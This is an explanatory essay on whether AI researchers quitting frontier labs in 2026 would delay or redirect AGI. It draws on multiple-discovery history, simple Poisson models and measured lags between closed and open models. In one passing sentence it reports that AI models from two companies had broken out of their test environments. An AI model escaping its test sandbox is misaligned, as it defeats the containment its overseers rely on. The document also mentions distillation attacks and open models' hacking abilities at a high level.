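# Would AGI be delayed or redirected if safety-minded scientists withdrew from AI research?

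## What would it mean for safety-minded scientists to withdraw from AI research?

Some researchers building the most advanced AI believe it could do catastrophic harm, and a few of them have stopped building it. People in AI safety have long disagreed about whether leaving has any effect on when powerful AI arrives or who builds it. The disagreement drew wide public attention in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a large amount of text. He had done this for three years, mostly at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and for the last four months at Anthropic. He was leaving the industry, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

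Coxon announced his resignation on X, writing that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), he thought that OpenAI's staff had not taken in how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the risk well but raced anyway because they believed no rival would be as responsible. He told Axios in an interview for *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he feared what competitive pressure would lead to later. He left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, though he still holds equity in OpenAI. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing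 all humans within a decade above 10 percent, but stayed in his job.

Accounts differ on the date of the post, but 8 September, American time, seems the safest. Fortune (2026) gives that date. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, gives Tuesday, which was the 8th, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) gives late Tuesday. The copy of the post in Harici's *Researcher quits Anthropic and warns AI firms gamble with lives*, from a Turkish outlet, is dated 9 September, probably because late Tuesday in the United States is already Wednesday in Turkey. Only Nolan's article gives Monday.

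AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. OpenAI's definition, as given by Fortune (2024), is similar but refers to economically valuable work. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, greeted OpenAI's Astra model with the words "AGI has arrived". If he is right, it is too late to delay AGI. But the people who resign out of fear of AI mostly have in mind something stronger, which they call superintelligence, meaning AI whose powers exceed those of humans.

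Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems able to do more, such as pretraining. Safety research is work that makes them behave as intended and do less harm. The line between the two is not sharp. According to Nolan, executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have claimed that more powerful models also tend to follow their users' intentions better, and if so, some work counts as both capabilities and safety research. "Safety-minded" describes what a person believes about the risk, so a safety-minded scientist need not be a safety researcher. Coxon, for example, is plainly safety-minded but spent his career on capabilities. A frontier company is one that trains the most capable AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google (through Google DeepMind).

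### Forms of withdrawal

Withdrawal is a researcher's decision to stop contributing to progress toward AGI. The simplest form is leaving quietly, which only removes the researcher's labour and know-how from the field. Nobody has a good count of people who leave this way. Newspapers compile their lists of leavers from people who wanted to be heard, so those lists probably overstate how often leavers speak out.

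Scientists who leave with a public warning withdraw the same labour and also send a message. The newsletter thezvi argues that the most worried employees feel they have to resign in order to talk. This argument has some merit, since companies can also try to buy the silence of those who leave. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him from voicing his concerns. But Hubinger spoke in public and kept his post, as did Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, who took care to write in a personal capacity. Resignation is therefore not the only way to be heard, though it may be more credible because the speaker gives up a job.

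A researcher can also refuse to join a company. The company then has one fewer candidate, but it doesn't lose a half-finished project or experience it relied on. Researchers can also withhold results, and may do so while staying in their jobs. Someone who finds a cheaper way to train models and keeps it from both colleagues and journals has withdrawn that contribution, even if they publish others.

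In a strike, researchers stop work together and name the terms on which they would come back. It is the only form of withdrawal that people plan from the start to reverse. Coxon's appeal to his former colleagues leaned toward a strike; The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes him suggesting that they take "this moment to call for different conditions". More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had signed a letter in July asking for tools to slow AI development deliberately, but a petition like this falls short of a strike because signing it doesn't require anyone to stop work.

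Moving to a rival company is not withdrawal either. The researcher does similar work for another employer, so the field loses little more than the weeks the move takes. Coxon was still in the AI race when he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, and he left it only in September 2026. Google's departures that summer were also mixed. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that several top researchers had left for competing laboratories, while other employees said they had resigned over a contract with the Pentagon. *Google DeepMind shakeup* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Jeff Dean, Oriol Vinyals and two colleagues left in August to found a startup. If the startup advances AI, the founders did not withdraw, regardless of what they thought of Google.

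Dean's case shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell why a researcher left. A note added to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), an essay by his former colleague Alex Turner, praises Dean for honouring a 2018 pledge by leaving, but concedes that no public information ties his exit to the Pentagon contract. Press lists also tend to group different kinds of exits together. NDTV's list of researchers who walked away includes two whom OpenAI dismissed in disputed circumstances. A company can also shrink its safety research without anyone choosing to leave. Gizmodo notes that two successive OpenAI teams, Superalignment and Mission Alignment, no longer exist.

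### Who left in 2026, and why

Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google in late September. He built tools for hardware design on a Google DeepMind team whose new chips were meant to make AI much faster and cheaper. He did not work on AI models directly, but cheaper computing lets everyone train larger ones, so his work counts as capabilities research in a broad sense. Ten months earlier, he had already written in *AI And Jesus In Late 2025* (O'Callahan, 2025) that he worked for Google DeepMind and that AI would most likely be disastrous for humanity. Financial Express' *'Want future work to be pro-human'* reports that he found it practically impossible to move to a Google project that did not speed AI up. He also said that the timing was related to a long-planned backpacking trip, not to the other resignations in the news.

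O'Callahan is unusual in having reasoned publicly about how much his exit would matter. In a post translated in Infobae's *Un trabajador de Google abandona su puesto por temor a una IA* (2026), he wrote that millions of people contribute to the acceleration of AI, so one person slowing down has minimal effect, though not zero in his case because some of his skills are rare. He had considered staying to influence events from inside, but judged that he could do about as much from outside. He now plans to study how AI agents debug code and whether better tools would make them more effective at it. Success there would add to what AI systems can do, so his withdrawal looks partial.

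David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the safety reports for 12 of its product launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. In an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he wrote that the company's culture leaves too little room for care between launches and that AI companies should adopt redundant safeguards like those of nuclear plants and busy airports. He thought new rules alone would not be enough. Business Today's *‘Not nearly careful enough’* quotes him as agreeing with others who recently left that the companies are too careless. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

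Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February. Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* reports that he had led its Safeguards Research Team since the company formed it in early 2025, and had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. In his public letter, Sharma warned that the world was in peril, and not only from AI. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk* quotes him on "a whole series of interconnected crises". He also wrote of constant pressure to set aside what matters most, as Tech Brew (2026) reported, and he planned to study poetry.

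Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, resigned over a contract that let the Pentagon use Google's Gemini models for any lawful purpose, with no restrictions on autonomous weapons or surveillance, according to OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026). In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he describes campaigning inside the company for months before leaving. Someone could share his objection without having a view on how soon AGI should arrive. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics hardware at OpenAI, left in March with similar worries about surveillance and autonomous weapons (Goldman, *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons*, 2026). René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android system, also resigned over military contracts, according to TechRadar.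 Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, left over advertising in ChatGPT.

Financial Express lists Sharma and Kalinowski among those who left over "similar safety concerns" to O'Callahan's, alongside Joe Benton of Anthropic and Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels of Google DeepMind. That grouping seems too broad for this question. Robinson, Sharma and Turner did safety work, so their exits took little or nothing directly from capabilities research. Coxon and O'Callahan are the ones whose absence could slow the development of more powerful AI simply by leaving work undone.

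### No effect, delay and redirection

A withdrawal may have no effect on AGI. It may delay AGI, so that the same kind of AGI, built by the same sort of people, arrives later. Or it may redirect AGI, changing who builds it, where, by what method, or how carefully, whether or not the date changes.

To tell these apart one has to make a counterfactual comparison, that is, to set the world in which the researcher leaves against the world in which the same researcher stays and everything else starts out the same. Write *T*(leave) and *T*(stay) for the dates at which AGI arrives in the two worlds. The change in the date is then

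*D* = *T*(leave) − *T*(stay).

If *D* is positive, the withdrawal delayed AGI. If *D* is zero and the same people build AGI in the same way, the withdrawal had no effect. *D* could also be negative. For example, if a departing safety researcher used to delay launches by asking awkward questions and the successor asks fewer, the company might move faster than before.

Comparing the time before a resignation with the time after it does not show what the resignation changed. AI systems kept improving after Coxon left, but they might have improved faster had he stayed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress a few days after Coxon's posts, but the timing does not show that Coxon influenced him. By then, AI models from both companies had broken out of their test environments, and the July letter had gathered its signatures.

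Nobody can observe both worlds, so claims about *D* rest on a judgment of replaceability, the degree to which others would do the work of someone who left. A syndicated article on NDTV predicts that, unless something changes, companies will simply replace staff who quit over safety. O'Callahan is less pessimistic about his own case, where he sees a tiny but real effect. The two views are closer than they look, because a company can fill a post with someone less skilled. It can also hire someone equally skilled who worries less about the risks, in which case AGI would arrive just as soon but be built with less care.

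Withdrawal can both delay AGI and redirect it to a different developer. Suppose a cautious company is on course to build AGI in January 2030 and a careless rival in July 2030. Several researchers leave the cautious company, which sets it back eight months, to September. The rival now builds AGI first, in July, six months later than the cautious company would have. If the departures had set the cautious company back only three months, it would still have built AGI first, in April, and AGI would have been delayed but not redirected.

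Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, is now urging researchers to leave the frontier companies, and Coxon has asked those who remain to reconsider what they are doing. The writer Scott Alexander argues against stopping before rivals do. Many worried insiders stay because, as The Next Web describes their reasoning, stopping alone would leave the frontier to whoever is least worried about it.

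## Why might shared scientific knowledge mean that withdrawal can only delay AGI?

A researcher who leaves a frontier company may well set it back, but some people in AI think that this can only postpone AGI. Their reasoning is much older than AI and applies to any science:

1. Each new result builds on a common stock of knowledge, tools and methods.
2. What goes into that stock becomes public sooner or later.
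3. Once the stock contains what the next step requires, many people are able to take that step.
4. So no individual can prevent the step by refusing to take it. A refusal only postpones it until someone else does the work.

AGI would come at the end of a long series of such steps. If nobody can block any of them, it seems to follow that nobody can block AGI, and that a withdrawal can change only when it arrives.

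### Early statements of the argument

The sociologist Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, traced the main ingredients of this idea to Francis Bacon, some 350 years earlier, and named Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein among the many who came upon it later. In his own version, discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. Withdrawal affects the second condition because it reduces the number of investigators. One researcher's departure leaves plenty of others working on the problem, but the departure of most of a field might not.

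The philosopher Bostrom (2009) generalized this idea in *The Future of Humanity* as the Technological Completion Conjecture. The conjecture is that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". Bostrom accepts that funding one field over another may bring some capabilities sooner. But he expects the neglected ones to be developed too, either by an indirect route or because better instruments and understanding make the direct route possible with a tiny effort.

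The conjecture requires only that research in general does not effectively cease. If every AI researcher stopped tomorrow while physics, neuroscience and chip design continued, that condition would still be met. Anyone who accepts the conjecture should therefore still expect AGI eventually, provided that AGI is possible and counts as an important basic capability.

Bostrom does not claim to have proved this, and he names two ways it could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of effort would achieve it. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research in general continues, as would have to happen for humanity to refuse AGI permanently.

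Carlson (2019), in *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology*, applied the same thinking to AGI, writing that all innovations will occur "in a matter of time". One of Carlson's examples is the nuclear bomb. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. They tested fusion bombs in November 1952 and November 1955, respectively. This is weak evidence that discoveries happen independently. Carlson concedes that spying hastened the Soviet fusion bomb, and after Hiroshima everyone knew that an atomic bomb could work. We therefore can't infer from these dates how soon anyone else would have built the bomb if the Americans had not.

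When Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies systems such as ChatGPT, left Google in May 2023, he told *The New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (Prakash, 2023, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*). He repeated the remark to Lazarus of *The Spectator* and added that China would not pause if the West did. His calling it an excuse suggests that he does not find the argument entirely convincing.

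A commenter in the forum thread *Geoff Hinton Quits Google* objected that Hinton is one of the few people who cannot say somebody else would have done his work. The objection has some merit. Hinton took up neural networks as a graduate student in 1972, about forty years before Google bought his company. The fewer people who work on a problem, the longer it may take for somebody else to solve it.

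### Evidence from multiple discovery

Most of the evidence that somebody else would do the work comes from multiple discovery, in which two or more people make the same finding independently. Ogburn and Thomas's *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922) lists 148 cases, taken mainly from histories of science. Four men found sunspots in 1611. Priestley and Scheele both discovered oxygen, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Bell and Gray filed descriptions of the telephone within hours of each other. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* adds the light bulb, which inventors in the United States, Britain and Russia each claimed. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor.

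Ogburn also argued from prehistory, as Allport reports in *Social Change*, a 1924 analysis of Ogburn's theory. Human skeletons from before the last ice age hardly differ from modern ones, while culture has changed enormously, so the growth of culture cannot depend on people becoming naturally more able. This seems right over tens of thousands of years, but it is little evidence of what would happen to a particular field if its most able people left for a decade.

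*Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes a 1961 paper in which Merton went further, holding that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", so that discoveries made only once need a special explanation. His evidence included Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century chemist and physicist. Many of Cavendish's findings remained unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again. If this is typical, a researcher who keeps a result secret only postpones it. But historians can make the comparison only for findings that survived in Cavendish's papers. If a scientist left no record of a result and nobody has found it since, historians cannot know that it was lost.

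*Multiple Discovery* (2026) reports that critics object that the theory does not account for discoveries made only once. Ogburn replied that nobody has any reason to reinvent something once it is widely known, so a single inventor does not show that others could not have invented it. That is fair, but it leaves open whether others could have.

A more serious difficulty is that no list can include discoveries that nobody has made. If half of the discoveries within reach in 1850 were still unmade today, Ogburn and Thomas would have compiled exactly the same list. Their cases therefore cannot show that every possible discovery gets made, although they do show that many discoveries had more than one person able to make them, which is enough to refute the view that each one needs its own genius.

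Some of the gaps between dates in the list are long. Gregor Mendel presented his results on heredity in 1865, and three other scientists reached them independently in 1900. This comes close to an experiment in withdrawal, because almost nobody noticed Mendel's paper and biology went on for 35 years much as if he had never written it. The three rediscoveries fit the shared-knowledge argument, but a field loses a great deal when it has to wait 35 years for a basic result.

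Even calculus, the standard example of independent discovery, allows for a substantial delay. Ogburn and Thomas date Newton's discovery to 1671 and Leibniz's to 1676, while Carlson dates them to 1665 and 1675. If Newton had refused to work on calculus, it might have come five or ten years later, depending on whose dates one uses.

### A simple model of the delay

The psychologist Simonton treats chance as the primary cause of scientific discovery. In his view logic, genius and the spirit of the times have significant roles, but they work mainly by helping or limiting a process in which scientists combine ideas more or less at random. To describe how often multiples occur, he used the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each number of events when events happen independently and at a steady average rate. If a discovery attracts *m* independent discoverers on average in some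 period, the probability that exactly *k* people make it is

P(*k*) = e⁻ᵐ mᵏ / *k*!

The list by Ogburn and Thomas allows a rough check of this. About 90 of their 148 entries have two discoverers, 36 have three, 9 have four and 13 have five or more. Under a Poisson distribution with mean *m*, the ratio of triples to doubles should be *m*/3. Here it is 0.4, so *m* is about 1.2. That value implies about 11 entries with four discoverers, close to the actual 9, but only about 3 with five or more. The surplus of entries with five or more is weaker evidence against a Poisson distribution than it looks, because in about half of those entries, including the telescope with its nine names, Ogburn and Thomas recorded rival claims without vouching for them.

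If *m* was about 1.2, the model implies a probability of e⁻¹·², or 30%, that nobody makes a given discovery in the period. For every 148 discoveries that two or more people made, there would be about 130 that were ripe but that nobody made in that time. This figure is very uncertain, because it extends the curve to cases that nobody can observe. Still, the statistical model that best explains multiples also implies that people miss many discoveries in a given period, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that discoveries are inevitable.

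The probability that at least one person makes the discovery within the period is 1 − e⁻ᵐ, and the average wait is 1/*m* periods. If the scientists who withdraw accounted for a tenth of the discovery rate, *m* falls by a tenth. The table uses a ten-year period.

| Average number of discoverers in ten years | Share of the discovery rate that leaves | Chance of discovery within ten years | Average wait |
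|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 63.2% | 10.0 years |
| 1 | 10% | 59.3% | 11.1 years |
| 1 | 40% | 45.1% | 16.7 years |
| 3 | none | 95.0% | 3.3 years |
| 3 | 10% | 93.3% | 3.7 years |
| 3 | 40% | 83.5% | 5.6 years |

If researchers who account for a tenth of the discovery rate leave, the average wait grows by 11% whether the expected number of discoverers, *m*, is 1 or 3, because 1/0.9 is 1.11. If those who account for 40% leave, it grows by 67%. The loss of a tenth adds about four months to the wait in the crowded field, compared with thirteen months in the field with one expected discoverer. The chance of discovery within the decade also falls less in the crowded field, from 95.0% to 93.3%, since several other people would probably have made the discovery anyway. Looking only at the chance of discovery within ten years therefore makes leaving a crowded field seem to matter very little, even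 though the percentage delay is the same as in a less crowded one.

These figures rest on strong assumptions. Losing a tenth of the discovery rate is different from losing a tenth of the staff, because a few people may account for much of the rate. The model also assumes that nobody replaces the leavers, and replacements would shorten the delay. It covers only one step, but AGI may need many successive steps. If the leavers held the same share of the discovery rate at every step, the whole path would lengthen by the same percentage. If they mattered at only one step, it would lengthen by a much smaller percentage.

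### How well the premises hold

New results do seem to build largely on shared knowledge. Most of the telegraph, for example, consisted of parts that people already knew, such as batteries, coils and circuits. But this knowledge grows only when people add to it. Ogburn compared its growth to compound interest, because the more there is to invent with, the more people invent. If he was right, a scientist who withdraws holds back a result and also leaves others with slightly less to build on. Some of this loss is temporary, since progress elsewhere may later make the missing result easy to obtain.

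A weaker version of the claim that knowledge becomes public sooner or later may still hold. An advance may leak, its owner may publish it, or someone else may rediscover it, as happened with Cavendish's work. Any of these is enough to support the conclusion that withdrawal only delays AGI, and how quickly one of them happens determines how long the delay lasts. But as Mendel's case shows, a result can be public for decades and have no effect because nobody who needs it has read it.

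The argument is most likely to go wrong in its claim that many people can take the next step, because people are tempted to apply what is true of each researcher to the whole group. Someone else might be able to do any one researcher's work, but it does not follow that someone else could do it if every researcher in the field left. Suppose that ten laboratories can each take a certain step and that nobody outside them can. If nine stop, the remaining laboratory can still take the step, but if all ten stop, nobody can take it until outsiders acquire the skills. Hinton's excuse is therefore reasonable for one scientist to give, but it would be a poor answer to a strike by most of the field.

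Coxon's position lies between these cases because he left alone but also asked his former colleagues to reconsider their work. His own absence can at most delay one company's work. The figures for a small share of the rate apply if his resignation mattered for the labour it removed, but the larger share applies if many others are expected to follow him, in which case it is also doubtful that the remaining researchers could carry on as before.

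### The gap between "eventually" and "inevitably"

If the discovery rate *m* stays constant, the probability that nobody has taken a step after *t* periods is e⁻ᵐᵗ, which shrinks toward zero as time passes. The "only delay" view rests on this result, because it means the discovery will come eventually, however small the rate, as long as the rate does not fall over time. But the delay could be long. If the chance of AGI in any one year were 1%, it would take 69 years to reach even odds. People who left AI research to cause such a delay would have good reason to be pleased, even if AGI were still coming.

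The rate can also fall over time, in which case the discovery may never be made. Suppose that *m* starts at 1 per decade and halves every decade, as people lose interest, public funding shrinks or restrictions tighten. Research never stops, but the expected number of discoverers over all future time is only 1.44, and the probability that nobody ever makes the discovery is 24%. If a tenth of the researchers had left at the start and stayed away, that probability would be 27%. Their withdrawal would have delayed the discovery in some possible futures and prevented it in others.

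Defenders of inevitability would reply that the rate for an important technology normally rises, since knowledge keeps growing and the reward for success stays large. That seems the natural expectation for AI, given how much money is now going into it. But it is an expectation about economics and politics, and it doesn't follow from the fact that scientists share their knowledge.

A delay can also change the order in which discoveries arrive. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, the writer Kevin Kelly argues that if history ran again, the same inventions would come in roughly the same order. He admits that no one could prove this indisputably without a time machine. His evidence is multiple discovery, similar sequences of technology on continents with little or no contact, and trends that have held steady when people tried to shift them, such as Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number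 of transistors on a chip). The wheel fits his view poorly, since people very probably invented it in only one place.

Bostrom's conjecture is compatible with more variation than Kelly's view. He allows that history could at some points take either of two paths, leading to quite different technological systems. He also writes that the consequences of new capabilities may depend on the order in which they arrive, on laws and culture, and on people's choices, and that people may never use a capability they obtain. His conjecture covers capabilities but not the methods that will provide them. Someone could accept it completely and still think that withdrawal might redirect AGI to a different developer or a safer design.

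The argument that withdrawal can only delay AGI is weakest when something else could stop AGI in the meantime. Suppose that AGI is one discovery away, with an average wait of ten years, and that in eight years governments will agree on and enforce a treaty forbidding it. Without any withdrawal, the probability that AGI arrives before the treaty is 55.1%. If withdrawal lowers the discovery rate by a tenth now, the probability falls to 51.3%. The withdrawal only slows discovery, but in nearly four cases out of a hundred it prevents AGI for as long as the treaty lasts.

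A believer in technological completion can object that the treaty would itself only delay AGI, because some government will eventually break it. That may be true, but a treaty that lasted for decades would give people time to learn much more about controlling AI. A stronger objection is that governments may never agree to a treaty, in year eight or any other year, in which case the delay would gain nothing from government action.

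A similar calculation applies to safer methods. Suppose that AGI and a reliable way of making it safe are each one discovery away, with the same average wait, so the safe method has a 50% chance of coming first. If researchers who account for a tenth of the discovery rate for AGI leave, that chance rises to 52.6%. If those who leave account for 40%, it rises to 62.5%. But if safety researchers leave in the same proportion, the chance returns to 50% and both discoveries come later on average. By this calculation, a capabilities researcher such as Coxon slightly improves the odds that the safe method comes first by leaving, while a safety researcher such as Turner worsens them unless he continues the work elsewhere.

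## How quickly does an AI advance spread beyond the people who made it?

Frontier companies no longer disclose how they train their best models, yet other companies usually match those models within a year. Rivals seem both to learn the methods through routes other than papers and to work them out for themselves. The speed matters to anyone thinking of leaving, because scientists have little power over the date of AGI if rivals can copy their methods in four months. They have more if they have skills that few other people share.

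### What companies still publish

In June 2017 eight researchers working at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all current language models. They described it in enough detail for others to build it, and OpenAI used it in its first GPT model a year later. OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-4 in March 2023, leaving the model's size, training data, hardware and training method out of its technical report and citing competition and safety.

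Frontier companies have stayed secretive since. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute, published a table estimating the computing used to train AI models. The estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which releases its models openly, is 9.7 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The table has only a figure marked as speculative for OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, and none for GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. If outsiders can't estimate even the amount of computing, they are unlikely to know the details of how these models were trained.

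The companies still publish a good deal about safety and misuse. In autumn 2026, for example, Anthropic described its tests of a Chinese rival's hacking abilities and its defences against copying. Neither description would help much in training a better model. Papers on training methods now come more from universities and from companies such as DeepSeek. The secretive companies read those papers too, so they probably learn more from published research on training than they reveal in it.

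### Released weights and copied outputs

Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. People can then run and adapt the model without knowing how its developers chose the data or which approaches failed, so a release spreads the model's abilities without the know-how that produced them. The developer cannot take the weights back once others have copied them.

How much spreads this way depends on what a few companies decide to release. The research firm RedMonk found that 51% of the 96 models it tracks are open in some form, according to @IT's Japanese summary of its analysis, *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*. But Meta has moved from its open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark, and companies generally wait longer than they used to between announcing a model and releasing its weights. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American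 Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, the leading laboratories keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear rivals would train on them.

Rivals can also do this with closed models. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, so it needs only paid or illicit access to the stronger model. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These figures come from Anthropic, the accuser, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny owing their progress to distillation.

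Distillation doesn't take much data. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the amount needed to distil DeepSeek's R1 model into smaller ones at about 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words). MiniMax alone may have got 100 billion from Claude. However, smaller copies perform worse. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, a copy with 32 billion parameters 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion 28.9%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the computing a follower needs by a factor of several, but not by a factor of ten.

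In October 2026 Anthropic said it had largely closed this route. According to its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggests that new methods cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Anthropic named Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, as a company that had tried to distil Claude, and Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Even if the figures are right, a 90% cut to a campaign of MiniMax's supposed size would leave 10 billion tokens, more than twice what it took to distil R1, though a 99% cut would leave 1 billion, which might seriously hamper distillation.

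### Staff moves and proof that something works

People take knowledge with them when they change jobs. California, home to most American frontier AI companies, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law forbids employees to take documents or use confidential methods, but they still remember which approaches failed. Coxon brought years of pretraining experience from OpenAI to Anthropic, and neither company could draw on it after he left the industry. Researchers move in both directions between richer and poorer companies, so these moves also help companies that are ahead.

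Sometimes a rival can reproduce an advance just from knowing that it is possible. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because other runners soon ran a mile in under four minutes after Roger Bannister first did it in 1954. A laboratory that knows an approach has worked elsewhere can commit staff and computers to it with much less fear of wasting them.

Google DeepMind showed the results of its protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 in late 2020 but at first gave only a high-level description of how it worked. A small academic team used that description to build a similar program, RoseTTAFold, and published it within seven months, on the same day that the full AlphaFold 2 paper came out. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on one measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Knowing that AlphaFold 2 worked, and roughly how, was therefore enough for the team to reproduce most of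 its accuracy.

### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model and counted back to the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. An earlier analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025 found an average lag of three months.

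Four months is at the low end of what these data support. The analysts counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of simulated re-estimates of the scores. If they had required it to have a higher score, the average lag would have been six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Open models also tend to do worse on tests with private questions, perhaps because their developers tune them more to the public ones.

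In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares how well Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June, and earlier closed models can attack computer systems. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer simulated attacks, including a 32-step break-in to a company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these results.

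AISI also cautioned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat the larger jump in hacking ability that it saw in April 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A partial answer came within months, when Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's next model could also build complete attacks on its own, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and restricted access to it. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Barry's more neutral comparison, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Both findings can be true, because a model can gain the same kind of ability as a rival and still be worse at it overall.

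The measured lag can vary greatly with the test used. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the closed models at its release in July 2024, according to the index used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, the same model matched GPT-4 more than a year after GPT-4's release, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. The lag also depends on the date of measurement. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December, because no better open model had appeared in the meantime.

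These figures measure the time between public releases, not the time an idea takes to spread. A company may have had its model for months before selling it, which would make the true lag longer. But ideas may also spread faster than models do, because followers have fewer chips. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu together, and a follower who learned a secret today might still need three months to train a model with it.

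The lag measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, this is different from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present position. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, but the gap has ranged from four months to 14. Tom's Hardware suggests that the gap could reach as much as nine months if American companies' defences against distillation slow Chinese developers further.

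The main limitation of these lags as evidence about withdrawal is that they all measure how long a follower takes to catch up with a leader. Suppose the leading company stops work and the next company is four months behind. The second company can reach the leader's old position in about four months, knowing that it's possible and perhaps training on the leader's outputs. After that it has to make new advances itself, and the figures don't show how fast it would make them. The short lags are good evidence that a researcher can't hold back something a company has already released, but much weaker evidence about an advance that nobody has made yet.

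### From o1 to R1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI explained that it had trained o1 by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to good ones. It also showed that o1 did better when it had longer to think. But it did not publish the training details, and it hid the full chains of reasoning from users, so competitors could not simply copy them.

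DeepSeek showed a preview of its own reasoning model on 20 November, 69 days after o1's preview. It released the weights of the finished model, R1, on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1's preview, together with a paper on how R1 was trained. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and, much more speculatively, that o1 took ten times as many.

OpenAI had released neither the weights nor the training method, so the most important thing DeepSeek learned from it was probably that reasoning models worked. Distillation, which means training on another model's outputs, may also have helped. Soon after R1 came out, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. Some analysts also suspect it because of the phrasing in the answers DeepSeek's models give, though Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give such clues.

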